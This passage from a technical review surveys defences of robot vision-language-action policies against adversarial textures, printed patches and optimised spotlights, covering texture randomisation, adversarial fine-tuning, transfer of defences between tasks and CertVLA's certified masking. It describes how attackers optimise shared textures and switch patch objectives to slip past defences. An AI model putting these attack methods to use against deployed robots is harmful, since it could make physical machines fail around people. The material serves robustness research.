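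Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet one of the regulation's requirements fully, the manufacturer need only come as close as possible. The regulation also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories and many household appliances covered by other EU directives, which may include some kitchen robots. Stricter assessment procedures apply to machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The regulation's list of definitions does not explain this phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after training.

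The EU's AI Act deals with manipulated inputs more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. However, these requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU adopted in July 2026, instructs the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

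They will cover only high-risk AI systems that are safety components of a machine or are themselves machinery. Under the Omnibus, an AI system that serves only convenience, automation or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules might therefore cover a policy that hands tools to a worker but not one that sorts screws behind a fence. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational-risk organisation, describes the change as reorganising duties rather than removing them. How much protection the change provides will depend on the Commission's text.

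## Tests of texture-invariant training

A patterned plate can mislead a policy only if the policy's actions depend on the plate's surface. Texture-invariant training aims to keep the actions the same when only surface appearance changes. Researchers developed it mainly to help policies work in new rooms or transfer from simulation to real robots, so nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary changes rather than adversarial ones.

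### A penalty or random textures

Let o be a camera image, õ an image of the same scene with different surfaces, and π(· | o, ℓ) the policy's probability distribution over actions for instruction ℓ. One method adds a penalty to the training objective:

L_inv = average of D_KL(π(· | o, ℓ) ‖ π(· | õ, ℓ)).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. A policy that ignored its camera would have a penalty of zero, so developers combine the penalty with an objective that rewards doing the task.

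The other method, domain randomisation, gives surfaces random textures in the training images and leaves the demonstrated actions unchanged. The texture then contains no information about the correct action, so the policy cannot learn a shortcut from it. Randomisation also penalises dependence on texture indirectly. Let f(s) be the commanded height with texture s, f̄ its average over all textures, and a the demonstrated height. Then

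average of (f(s) − a)² = (f̄ − a)² + variance of f(s).

The variance is a squared-error version of the invariance penalty. Randomisation fixes the variance's weight at 1, whereas developers can choose the weight of an explicit penalty.

### Where the textures come from and what they cost

In simulation, the developer can assign new textures directly. *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation* (Garcia, Strudel and colleagues, 2023) used 1,203 realistic textures, which worked much better than computer-generated checkers, gradients and noise in a cube-locating test. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an image-generation model to make 20,000 textures from 1,000 descriptions and kept 11,000 after human review.

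Changing the textures in real-world demonstrations first requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. *WARPED* (Freeman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns videos of people handling objects into training images for a robot's wrist camera and gives the object models new textures. The conversion takes about seven minutes of computing per demonstration, or three and a half hours for the 30 demonstrations of one task. The resulting policies handled most unfamiliar objects better than policies trained on remote-controlled demonstrations. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new textures, because *WARPED* also varied object positions and camera settings, and the remote-controlled demonstrations had no augmented images.

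Rendering is fast once the three-dimensional models exist. In *Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), one consumer graphics card produced 51 demonstrations a minute, while a person controlling the robot recorded 1.7. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead repainted recorded images, which requires no three-dimensional models.

Changing the colours of whole images adds almost no training time. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that training a small VLA model took about 114 hours with or without such changes. But this method cannot put a new print on a plate while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

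### Gains on real robots and in simulation

Garcia and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation for seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and straightening a rope, and tested them on a real arm. Each policy learned one task and attempted it 20 times.

| Training images | Mean successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Altered colours and small image shifts only | 0 |
| Also random textures on the robot, table, wall and floor | 11.3 |
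| Also random lighting and small changes of object colour | 14.0 |
| Also small changes of camera position | 17.9 |

(The last mean is recalculated from the seven task results. Garcia and colleagues report 18.6.) Random textures made the largest difference, but they helped by reducing the gap between simulated and real images. A policy trained on real images does not have that gap.

A separate cube-stacking test comes closer to measuring robustness. When Garcia and colleagues covered the table with a patterned cloth, the policy trained with randomisation succeeded in all 20 attempts, while a policy trained on 150 real demonstrations succeeded in one. Both had succeeded every time on the bare table. When the team changed the cubes' colours instead, the two policies succeeded 18 and 19 times. The randomised policy had a large advantage when the table changed, but none when the cubes did. In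 its training, the table's texture had varied widely and the cubes' colours only slightly. The randomised policy was also trained on 2,000 demonstrations, so texture may not explain the whole difference on the cloth.

The RoboTwin experiment controls better for the amount of data. The researchers trained RDT and π0 on 9,600 simulated demonstrations of 32 tasks, using either clean or randomised scenes. They then fine-tuned each model on new tasks with 50 clean demonstrations per task and tested it in randomised scenes. RDT succeeded in 14.6% of attempts after clean training and 24.8% after randomised training. For π0, the figures were 24.9% and 29.1%.

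These gains are uncertain because they are averages over only eight tasks. Stacking two bowls accounts for half of RDT's gain, and π0 did worse on two tasks after randomised training. Treating each task as one observation, the 95% interval for the gain is about −3 to 23 points for RDT and −5 to 13 for π0. The randomisation also covered clutter, lighting, table height and the wording of instructions, so how much the textures contributed is unknown. The random textures were applied to tabletops and backgrounds, while UniTexture changes the plate or bowl.

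RoboTwin also trained RDT for four tasks on a real two-armed robot. With ten real demonstrations per task, RDT succeeded in 9% of attempts in cluttered scenes with new backgrounds. Adding 1,000 randomised simulated demonstrations raised this to 42%. RoboTwin did not test adding 1,000 clean simulated demonstrations instead, so the improvement may come partly from having a hundred times as much data.

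### When more variation hurts

Yu and colleagues found that adding visual variation to training images can harm a policy. They trained two policies to put a mug on a coffee maker, each on 1,000 rendered demonstrations, and tested them on a real robot. The standard images already varied in lighting, camera position and object placement. Adding many more backgrounds and tabletop textures reduced the success rate of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, from 73.3% to 35.3%, and that of Diffusion Policy from 53.3% to 33.3%.

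Each figure comes from about 15 attempts, so the 95% interval for π0-FAST's 38-point drop extends about 33 points either way, and Diffusion Policy's drop could be due to chance. No whole number of successes in 15 attempts gives the reported 35.3%, and elsewhere Yu and colleagues report a different figure, 80.0%, for π0-FAST with the standard images.

If the harm is real, the training schedule may have caused it. Both versions were trained on the same number of demonstrations for the same number of steps, so the varied version had less training on each appearance. The standard images, rendered from scans of the real objects, may also have been realistic enough that the robot gained little from more variety. Yu and colleagues do not report results on an unfamiliar tabletop, where the additional textures could have helped.

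### When colour identifies the object

The main objection to texture-invariant training is that appearance sometimes defines the task. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the red cup", and a red and a blue cup of the same shape stand side by side. A policy that ignores colour reaches for the left cup with some probability p, so it chooses correctly with probability p when the red cup is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. If both arrangements are equally common, the policy chooses correctly half the time whatever p is, so its success rate is at most 50%.

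Watanabe and colleagues measured this effect while testing a defence against coloured spotlights. Their attack searches for the spotlight colour, brightness, height and beam width that make a policy fail most badly, then uses the same settings for every task. In simulation, it reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, to zero on three LIBERO suites. They then trained SmolVLA on images with randomly changed hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. On LIBERO-Object, the model trained this way succeeded in 89.8% of attempts in normal light and 93.2% under the spotlight.

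The policy with this apparently near-perfect defence had stopped using colour. It succeeded in 90.5% of attempts on greyscale camera images, compared with 10.0% for the version trained on unaltered images. LIBERO could not reveal this loss because its tasks rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour.

The team therefore instructed a real robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball. They compared the fully randomised training with ChromaGuard, a version that varies the other four properties but leaves hue unchanged. Each success rate comes from 80 attempts. The last column is calculated only from successes and wrong-ball grasps.

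| Policy | Training images | Success, normal light (%) | Success, spotlight (%) | Right ball chosen, normal light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Unaltered | 78.8 | 21.3 | 97 |
| SmolVLA | All five properties varied | 48.8 | 37.5 | 51 |
| SmolVLA | Hue unchanged (ChromaGuard) | 95.0 | 88.8 | 100 |
| π0.5 | Unaltered | 47.5 | 18.8 | 52 |
| π0.5 | All five properties varied | 40.0 | 47.5 | 46 |
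| π0.5 | Hue unchanged (ChromaGuard) | 51.3 | 55.0 | 51 |

With all properties varied, SmolVLA chose the right ball 51% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from the argument about the cups. Keeping hue unchanged restored its ability to tell the balls apart. π0.5 was guessing even after training on unaltered images, and Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to its earlier training. The π0.5 result therefore cannot show whether randomisation destroys an ability to use colour, and ChromaGuard did not give the model that ability.

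ChromaGuard is better suited to defending against lamps than against patterned plates, because it changes the saturation or brightness of the whole image at once, whereas an adversarial texture changes neighbouring points of one object in different ways. An attacker can also still use hue. Even a policy that received only greyscale images could be attacked. In the earlier linear model, reducing the patterned plate from 7,500 colour values to 2,500 brightness values lowers the largest possible advantage of an adversarial pattern over a random one from about 87 to 50.

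### Rewarding the right reactions

A policy should ignore some visual changes and react to others. Peng, Fu and colleagues built this distinction into the training objective in *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026). Their method, PAIR-VLA, fine-tunes a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries the task in simulation and is rewarded for success. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning alone had no clear advantage over training on demonstrations when policies faced visual changes. Luo, Wen and colleagues observe in *RoVLA* (2026) that other methods for making VLA models robust rarely enforce invariance.

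For each camera image o, PAIR-VLA makes two variants. One, õ, has a different background and no irrelevant objects, so the correct action is the same. In the other, o′, the target object has moved or turned, so the correct action may differ. The method minimises

L_task + α L_inv − β × average of min(c, D_KL(π(· | o, ℓ) ‖ π(· | o′, ℓ))),

where L_task is the usual reinforcement-learning loss and α and β are weights. The last term rewards the policy for acting differently when the object moves. The cap c stops the policy from increasing this difference without limit. The term does not specify which new action is right, so the policy still has to learn that from the task reward.

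Peng and colleagues tested the method on one kind of simulated task, putting an object on a plate among distracting objects. The table gives π0.5's success rates, in percent, under changes that were absent from its training. Each figure comes from a test of 384 episodes, except the one for clutter, which averages several such tests.

| Training objective | Table texture | Lighting | Target pose | Clutter | Mean |
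|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| With invariance | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| With sensitivity | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

The invariance term produced most of the gain. It even helped with new lighting, which the paired images did not vary. Adding the sensitivity term improved results with new table textures by another 7 points, although that term barely helped there on its own. The full method also raised OpenVLA's mean success rate from 77.9% to 87.0%.

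The method adds no computation when the robot runs. OpenVLA reached 90% success in about 80 training steps instead of 240, but each step requires the policy to process two additional versions of every image. Peng and colleagues used exact object outlines from the simulator. On real recordings, a segmentation model would have to estimate them.

These outlines also limit what the policy learns to ignore. When PAIR-VLA replaces the background, it keeps the pixels of the robot, the target object and the plate, so training never penalizes the policy for reacting to a new print on the plate, the kind of surface UniTexture changes. A patterned tablecloth, like those in DMT-Attack, would be part of the background that PAIR-VLA replaces, but Peng and colleagues did not test any computed pattern.

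The method could in principle handle colour as well. For "pick up the red cup", one variant would put a new print on the cup but keep it recognisably red, and the other would swap the colours of the two cups. Someone would have to decide which features matter for each instruction, since "pick up the striped cup" would need different pairs.

### Why random textures miss the worst one

Most random textures have little effect on strong policies. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of attempts when Dai and colleagues put random noise on the plate. In Chen and colleagues' Tex3D experiments on the same suite, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 8.8% of attempts with noise on the objects and in at most 6.8% with plain colours. Training either policy on more noise or plain colours would therefore correct few mistakes.

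In the earlier linear example, a random pattern typically moved the gripper's commanded height by 0.1 mm. If the policy's other errors are about 2 mm, they add 4 mm² to the average squared error, while random textures add 0.01 mm², about a quarter of one per cent as much. In that case, training on random textures provides only a weak signal for reducing the error they cause.

Training on random textures can still help in this model. If it made the policy ten times less sensitive to random patterns by shrinking its whole gradient, the worst pattern would also move the gripper only a tenth as far. An explicit penalty with a large weight could shrink the gradient further. However, Peng and colleagues tried weights of 1, 2 and 4 for their invariance term and got the best results with 1, so a larger weight may hurt performance. A real policy can also be stable around every texture it has seen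 and still be disrupted by a very different one.

Such textures are unlikely to appear by chance. If one in a million is harmful, as in the earlier example, a library of 11,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. UniTexture instead makes 50,050 updates to a single texture, each using the policy's gradients on eight images.

Random sampling worked much better against the spotlight because a lamp has only six adjustable settings. If the harmful range covers half of each setting's range, one random lamp in 64 falls within it. Random lamps alone cut the ordinary SmolVLA's success on LIBERO-Object from 89.4% to 7.8%, close to the 0% with the optimised lamp. Watanabe and colleagues defined their training objective by the worst change of colour, but approximated it with random changes because finding the worst one at every step would take too much computing. This is a reasonable substitute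 with six settings, but with 7,500 colour values, the chance that they all fall in the harmful half of their ranges is 1 in 2 to the power of 7,500.

A policy trained on thousands of realistic generated textures could still fail when an attacker selects a texture from the same generator. Xia and colleagues disrupted π0.5 with natural-looking surfaces from the same kind of source as RoboTwin's library, and they did not need the policy's gradients to find them. Chen and colleagues suspect that small changes to a texture do so much damage because the images in robot datasets are clean, but they did not retrain a policy on more varied images.

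### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested texture-invariant training against an optimised texture shared across tasks. The spotlight experiments come closest because they used one lamp setting for every task in a suite, but a lamp gives the attacker far fewer choices than a texture does.

The experiment could start from the π0.5 model that Dai and colleagues attacked, which tolerates noise but not the optimised plate. Researchers would fine-tune four copies on the same demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, for the same number of steps:

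- one on the original images
- one with random textures on the table and walls
- one with random textures on the plate and bowl as well
- one on the third copy's images, with an invariance penalty added

They would then compute a new shared texture against each copy, rather than reuse the texture from the first, because training might only change which texture causes failure. They should repeat each optimisation from several starting textures and for several target movements, and add a search that uses only the policy's outputs. If that search succeeded where the gradient attack failed, the apparent protection would be due to gradient masking.

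The simulator itself should render the finished textures in the tests. With 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks, an overall success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4 points if the attempts were independent. The researchers should also report each task separately, since a defence might protect eight tasks and leave two failing every time. The same four copies should also attempt a task with two bowls that differ only in colour. The researchers should first confirm that the starting model can do this task, because the π0.5 in the spotlight study could not.

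If the third copy still succeeded 80% of the time against a texture optimised for it, while the first fell to 33% against its own, random textures would be a useful defence despite the arguments above. If both fell to about 33% but the third copy withstood the texture computed for the first, the training would stop an attacker who reuses an old plate but not one who can download the new policy and optimise a texture against it. If the fourth copy did better than the third, the improvement would come from the penalty, since both were trained on the same images.

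## Tests of adversarial fine-tuning and its transfer between tasks

Random textures rarely include the few that make a policy fail. Adversarial fine-tuning instead computes harmful patterns during training and teaches the policy to act as it would without them. Most published tests on robot policies use flat patches or camera disturbances, and few let the attacker adapt to the defence.

### One round of training

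The training objective has two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(π_θ(o ⊕ δ, ℓ), a) ],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, o ⊕ δ is the camera image with pattern δ in it, ℓ is the instruction, a is the demonstrated action and L measures the error. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so developers take a few gradient steps towards it. The protection therefore depends on how strong this attack is and which patterns it can produce.

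Xu and colleagues train only the image encoder. In each round, they paste a patch into a batch of recorded images and improve it by one gradient step of EDPA, their feature-disrupting attack. They then adjust the encoder E to minimise

½‖E(o) − E₀(o)‖² + ½‖E(o ⊕ δ) − E₀(o)‖²,

where E₀ is the original encoder. The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were, so the rest of the policy still works without retraining. The second pulls the features of the patched image towards those of the clean one. After every 1,000 rounds the patch restarts from random noise, which exposes the encoder to many different patches.

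This training has two weaknesses. It updates each patch at most 1,000 times, whereas an attacker can update one patch 50,000 times, as Xu and colleagues did. The patch may also cover the bowl, in which case the encoder learns to indicate a bowl that isn't visible in the image.

### Four defences in numbers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tuned policies to withstand 17 kinds of disturbance to images, instructions, actions and surroundings. At each training step n, their method picks the input disturbance i with the highest value of

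rᵢ + α√(log n / nᵢ),

where rᵢ is the amount by which the disturbance raises the training loss, nᵢ is the number of times the method has picked it, and α is a weight. The second term gives rarely used disturbances a turn. The method also computes worst-case noise for the demonstrated actions and faint worst-case noise for the images.

Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, studied attacks on a robot's camera that use lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals or ultrasound. As a defence, they mixed attacked images into the training data at a rate of 0.3, choosing the attack and its strength at random. They call this adversarial training, but it does not search for the worst case.

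In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) split training into two stages. The policy first learns from increasingly severe disturbances, to the instructions and then to the images, and afterwards from clean data alone. They argue that mixing the two kinds of data produces conflicting gradients, because clean data train the policy to attend to fine detail while disturbed data train it to ignore that detail.

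The table gives success rates in percent on the four LIBERO suites. The rows for EDPA and Phantom Menace are averages of the published results for each suite.

| Defence and policy | Clean, before | Clean, after | Disturbed, before | Disturbed, after | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA's defence, OpenVLA | 74.7 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 34.2 | EDPA patches |
| RobustVLA, π0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 62.6 | 76.6 | 17 kinds |
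| Phantom Menace, OpenVLA | 76.5 | 73.7 | 27.7 | 50.9 | six camera attacks, medium strength |
| Phantom Menace, π0 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 91.9 | six camera attacks, medium strength |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA | 70.3 | 69.3 | 47.0 | 51.3 | visual kinds used in training |

EDPA's defence almost eliminated the harm from random patches, raising success from 53.3% to 72.9%. Against optimised patches, success with the defence ranged from 60.6% on Spatial to 8.8% on Long. The defence also gave some protection against two older attacks by Wang and colleagues that it had not trained on, raising success from about 3% to 22% under one and 39% under the other.

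RobustVLA's largest gains were against image faults. With dead pixels, for example, π0's success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. Searching for harmful disturbances seems to matter, because when Guo and colleagues trained π0 on randomly chosen input disturbances, it averaged 61.8%, no better than the original. They also tested a real arm with 25 demonstrations per task. On one task with disturbances, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time and RobustVLA 92.5%, apparently in 40 attempts each.

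In *Phantom Menace*, training improved OpenVLA least against projected light, the attack most like an adversarial pattern (42.5% before and 45.2% after). π0 had little room to improve in simulation, but the simulated attacks may have been too mild. On a real robot, the undefended π0 succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts under the same six types of attack. Lu and colleagues report no real-robot results for the defended policies.

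STRONG-VLA's two-stage training made almost no difference to visual robustness. It had a 51.3% success rate on the visual disturbances used in training, compared with 51.1% for mixing clean and disturbed data in a single stage. The severity of the training disturbances mattered far more. OpenVLA trained with STRONG-VLA succeeded in 65% of attempts under the Gaussian noise that Xie and colleagues normally used, but in 1% under the stronger noise of the RobustVLA tests, where RobustVLA succeeded in 60.9%.

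The RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA tests did not use visual patterns optimised against the finished policy. The attackers in *Phantom Menace* had no access to the model, and the defence was tested on the same six attacks used to train it. Xu and colleagues used optimised patches, but their main text does not mention recomputing them for the fine-tuned encoder.

### Adding one task's defence to another policy

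Adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of computing, and a company with many specialised policies would have to repeat it for each one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested whether a defence learned on some tasks could protect policies for others. Their main experiments use OpenVLA-OFT, with a separate copy for each LIBERO suite. They applied EDPA's encoder training to the Spatial and Object copies for 50,000 steps each and recorded how the encoder's weights changed:

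Δᵢ = θᵢ(after) − θᵢ(before).

They then added these changes, weight by weight, to the encoder of the Goal or Long copy and left the rest of that policy unchanged. The encoders must have the same design and starting weights for this to work. The procedure requires access to the target policy's parameters, but no attacked images from its tasks and no further training.

Combining two updates is less simple than averaging them. If two updates have the same length r and the cosine between them is c, their average has length

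r√((1 + c)/2).

The Spatial and Object updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.094, so their average was only 0.74 times as long as a typical single update. SN-TRV, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the direction of the average and multiplies its length by 1.35 to match that of a typical single update.

The next table gives success rates in percent, each measured over 500 episodes. The attacks use a separate patch in each of the two camera views. "Original" patches were computed against the undefended policy, and "recomputed" patches were computed against each defended policy with the same 50,000 steps.

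| Defence | Goal, clean | Goal, original | Goal, recomputed | Long, clean | Long, original | Long, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Spatial update | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Plain average | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| SN-TRV | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Training on the target suite | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

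A single update from Spatial raised success on Goal from 22.2% to 87.2%, although the encoder had never been trained on attacked images from Goal tasks. The suites evidently share much of the weakness that these patches exploit. This transfer of the defense between tasks parallels the finding that one pattern can disrupt many tasks. It also agrees with the theory of Watkins and colleagues, in which features from adversarial training on several tasks help on a new one.

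The length of the update has a large effect on success. Stretching the average by a factor of 1.25 or √2 gave results within 5 points of SN-TRV's. Doubling it, which is the same as adding the two updates, reduced success under attack to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and clean success on Long to 76.8%. SN-TRV sets the length from the source updates alone, so the team did not tune it on the target tasks.

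The π0 results may be the most relevant to multitask policies. Zhang and colleagues started both source updates from the same π0 checkpoint, and Xu and colleagues describe the π0 model for LIBERO as one policy for all four suites. If Zhang and colleagues used that model, they trained one multitask policy against patches on 20 tasks and tested it on 20 others. Under the original patches, π0 succeeded in 49.6% of attempts on Goal without a defence and 89.8% with SN-TRV. On Long, the defence increased its success rate from 32.8% to 71.4%, but clean success there fell by about 5 points, to 75.8%.

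### When the attacker knows the defence

Some of the protection against the original patches may arise only because the attacker computed them for one encoder and the defence replaced it with another. Zhang and colleagues do not report a control with a random weight change of the same length, which would have shown how large this effect is. They do report results with recomputed patches, which address the problem more directly. The defended policies kept most of their protection on Goal, but on Long the policy trained on its own suite fell from 85.2% to 43.8%, so the original patches had made the defence look about twice as good as it was.

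Even this attacker used the same objective as the defence's training. An attacker who knew which defence a company had chosen could use a different objective. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a patch called AGSD that draws the policy's attention to itself when the policy chooses an action. The paper's defence, SARF, trains the encoder to match an unattacked copy of the policy in three respects: the image features, the action tokens' attention to each part of the image, and the similarities between the regions most relevant to the instruction. SARF reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate under AGSD from 100% to 28.6%.

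Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the two defences on OpenVLA. Without a defence, OpenVLA never succeeded under either patch. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Defence | Goal, EDPA patch | Goal, AGSD patch | Long, EDPA patch | Long, AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA's, trained on the target suite | 60.4 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| EDPA's, transferred with SN-TRV | 59.2 | 2.0 | 27.4 | 0.8 |
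| SARF, trained on the target suite | 74.6 | 73.0 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| SARF, transferred with SN-TRV | 72.4 | 71.8 | 44.0 | 43.2 |

EDPA's defence gave almost no protection against AGSD, and it kept this gap along with its protection when transferred to another suite. An attacker would only need to switch to the AGSD patch, without recomputing anything. SARF withstood both patches, but the same group designed SARF and AGSD, and the patches in this comparison were generated on undefended policies.

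(Xu and colleagues report much lower success for their own defence under EDPA, 26.1% on Goal and 8.8% on Long. Recomputed patches could explain the difference, as could a different patch position.)

None of these experiments used a patterned object. Zhang and colleagues cite UniTexture as evidence that tasks share weaknesses, but they tested their defence only on flat patches. A patterned plate that turns and shrinks in the image could affect the encoder differently from a flat patch. The AGSD result is another reason not to assume that protection against patches carries over to objects.

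### Printed patches on a real arm

For the physical trials, Zhang and colleagues used π0 on a PiPER arm with two cameras. They printed EDPA patches, varied the object positions and viewpoints, and ran 100 trials for each task and condition. They tested each task with updates from two of the other tasks. "Single update" is the mean of two tests, one with each update alone. All figures are success rates in percent.

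| Task | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, single update | Patch, SN-TRV | Patch, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82 | 29 | 35 | 55 | 59 |
| Open a drawer | 70 | 22 | 28 | 47 | 50 |
| Stack a cube | 64 | 18 | 25 | 41 | 43 |
| Long task | 56 | 12 | 22 | 40 | 42 |
| Mean | 68.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

SN-TRV recovered about half of the success lost to the patches. It did slightly worse than training on the task itself, but chance could explain the difference. Transfer therefore loses little here, though neither defence came close to restoring normal performance.

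Single updates did much worse on the real arm than in simulation, recovering 15% of the loss. In simulation, the Spatial update alone had recovered 81% of π0's loss on Goal and 64% on Long. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why combining two weak updates worked so much better. The trials also did not include a random printed patch, so some of the damage may come from having any bold pattern in view. Zhang and colleagues also do not describe recomputing the printed patches for the defended policies.

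### The objection of 2021

Robot researchers had doubts about adversarial training before VLA models existed. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested it on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised gestures in camera images and switched person-following on or off. Another mapped 541 laser distance readings to one of seven movements.

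They distinguished three kinds of error. A transient error, such as one misread video frame, is a large error on a single input when the outputs for all similar inputs are correct. A systematic error, such as a constant pull to the left, affects every input. A conditional error occurs only in certain situations. They proved, under some assumptions, that worst-case training tends to cause conditional errors. The training forces the network to keep its largest error on a protected set of inputs below a threshold. If the network cannot fit all its data that well, the remaining error falls on inputs outside the set, probably those close to the set's edge.

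The team trained the laser network never to drive forward when the readings showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres, at three levels of strictness. Its accuracy on recorded data fell from 84.7% with normal training to 76.8%, 73.4% and 53.2% as strictness increased. It completed all seven driving scenarios after normal training, but five, four and none at the three levels. At the lowest level, where accuracy fell by about eight points, the robot failed to get through a narrow hallway or around boxes. At the lower two levels, all the failures happened while it was driving forward, in situations close to those where the training forbade this.

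Accuracy was a poor guide for the gesture network too. Training against pixel changes of one brightness level lowered its accuracy from 98.4% to 92.8%, yet the number of misread gestures that switched the robot's mode stayed at two. With changes of two levels, accuracy fell to 71.9% and the number of such errors rose to 18. These errors were spread across all the scenarios, which is consistent with their being transient. However, seven scenarios per network is a small sample. The normally trained laser network also had a serious flaw, since an attacker could make it choose "forward" when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead.

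*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) repeated the assessment with 456 networks and newer techniques. In simulated driving, most normally trained networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in their training data. None of the networks trained against the larger pixel changes drove safely. Adversarial training made every type of network worse in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training data. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

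The gesture results were more encouraging for large models. The most accurate network recognised 94.1% of new images but only 0.8% of attacked ones. The largest vision transformer, trained with an additional method that also perturbs the network's weights, recognised 88.9% of new images and 89.7% of attacked ones. With normal training, the same transformer had recognised 85.9% of new images, so the robust training did not measurably reduce its accuracy on them.

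### How far newer results answer it

The defences of 2025 and 2026 reduced clean performance much less than the 2021 training did. RobustVLA lowered π0's success rate by half a point, and EDPA's defence lowered OpenVLA's by one and a half points. VLA models are much larger than the networks of 2021, which may help, as the 2022 trend suggests. EDPA's defence and SARF also keep the encoder's features close to their original values, which the 2021 training did not do.

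But these figures are averages, so they don't answer the objection that averages hide concentrated errors. A half-point fall in average success over 40 tasks could mean a small drop on every task or a 20-point drop on one. A policy can also lose an ability and still score well on LIBERO, as Watanabe and colleagues found with a defended policy that had stopped using colour. Zhang and colleagues cite work on policies with several cameras in which adversarial training led to a failure called "view collapse", so new kinds of error are still a concern.

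There is some evidence against the 2022 finding that adversarial training does harm in unfamiliar conditions. With STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA's success rate under visual disturbances absent from training stayed at 68.6%, and RobustVLA raised π0's success rate under external forces, also absent from training, from 37.1% to 40.8%. However, neither method trains against optimised patches. The PiPER trials could have shown whether patch defences lower a real robot's success rate when no patch is present, but Zhang and colleagues report that rate only for the undefended policies.

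## Tests of defences that act while the robot runs

Some defences intervene during the task by altering the camera image, checking the policy's actions or stopping the arm. They leave the policy's parameters unchanged, whereas adversarial fine-tuning changes them before the robot starts work. Simple image filters barely weakened the effect of Tex3D's textures, so newer methods try to find the harmful part of the image or keep it from affecting the action.

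### How CertVLA checks an action

CertVLA, by Lu and colleagues, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a pattern occupies only a small part of the image, covering that part removes its influence. The defence doesn't know where the pattern is, so it tries a fixed grid of square masks. If each mask is M pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, at least one mask completely covers any square up to

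P = M − s + 1

pixels wide. With masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, P is 38. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a pattern takes up at most 3% of the area, while each mask hides 11%.

Each time the policy processes a new image, CertVLA applies one mask i and computes a block of actions Aᵢ. It then adds each second mask j in turn and computes Aᵢⱼ. If no second mask changes the actions much, the robot executes Aᵢ. Otherwise CertVLA repeats the check with the next mask i.

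The actions are continuous, so the comparison needs a tolerance. CertVLA expresses each difference as a share of the largest deviation possible in that dimension and averages these shares to get a distance d. Some pairs of masks change the actions even on clean images, for example because they hide the gripper. Lu and colleagues therefore recorded clean episodes and took the 95th percentile of d for each pair, Qᵢⱼ. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the check is

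d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ)/Qᵢⱼ ≤ τ for every j.

They calibrated the threshold τ on a second group of clean episodes. For each episode, they found the smallest τ at which every image has at least one first mask that passes. They then chose τ so that a new clean episode passes from start to finish with a probability of at least 1 − α, assuming it resembles the calibration episodes. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the guaranteed probability is only 50%.

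### What the certificate guarantees

If the pattern fits into a square P pixels wide in every camera image, some second mask covers it completely. The policy's output with that mask is the same as if the pattern were not there. Since Aᵢ passed the check against every second mask, the robot's actions are close to this output. The argument holds for any colours, so it covers textures shared across tasks as well as those fitted to one. It also holds for an attacker who knows the defence and for a pattern that moves during the episode.

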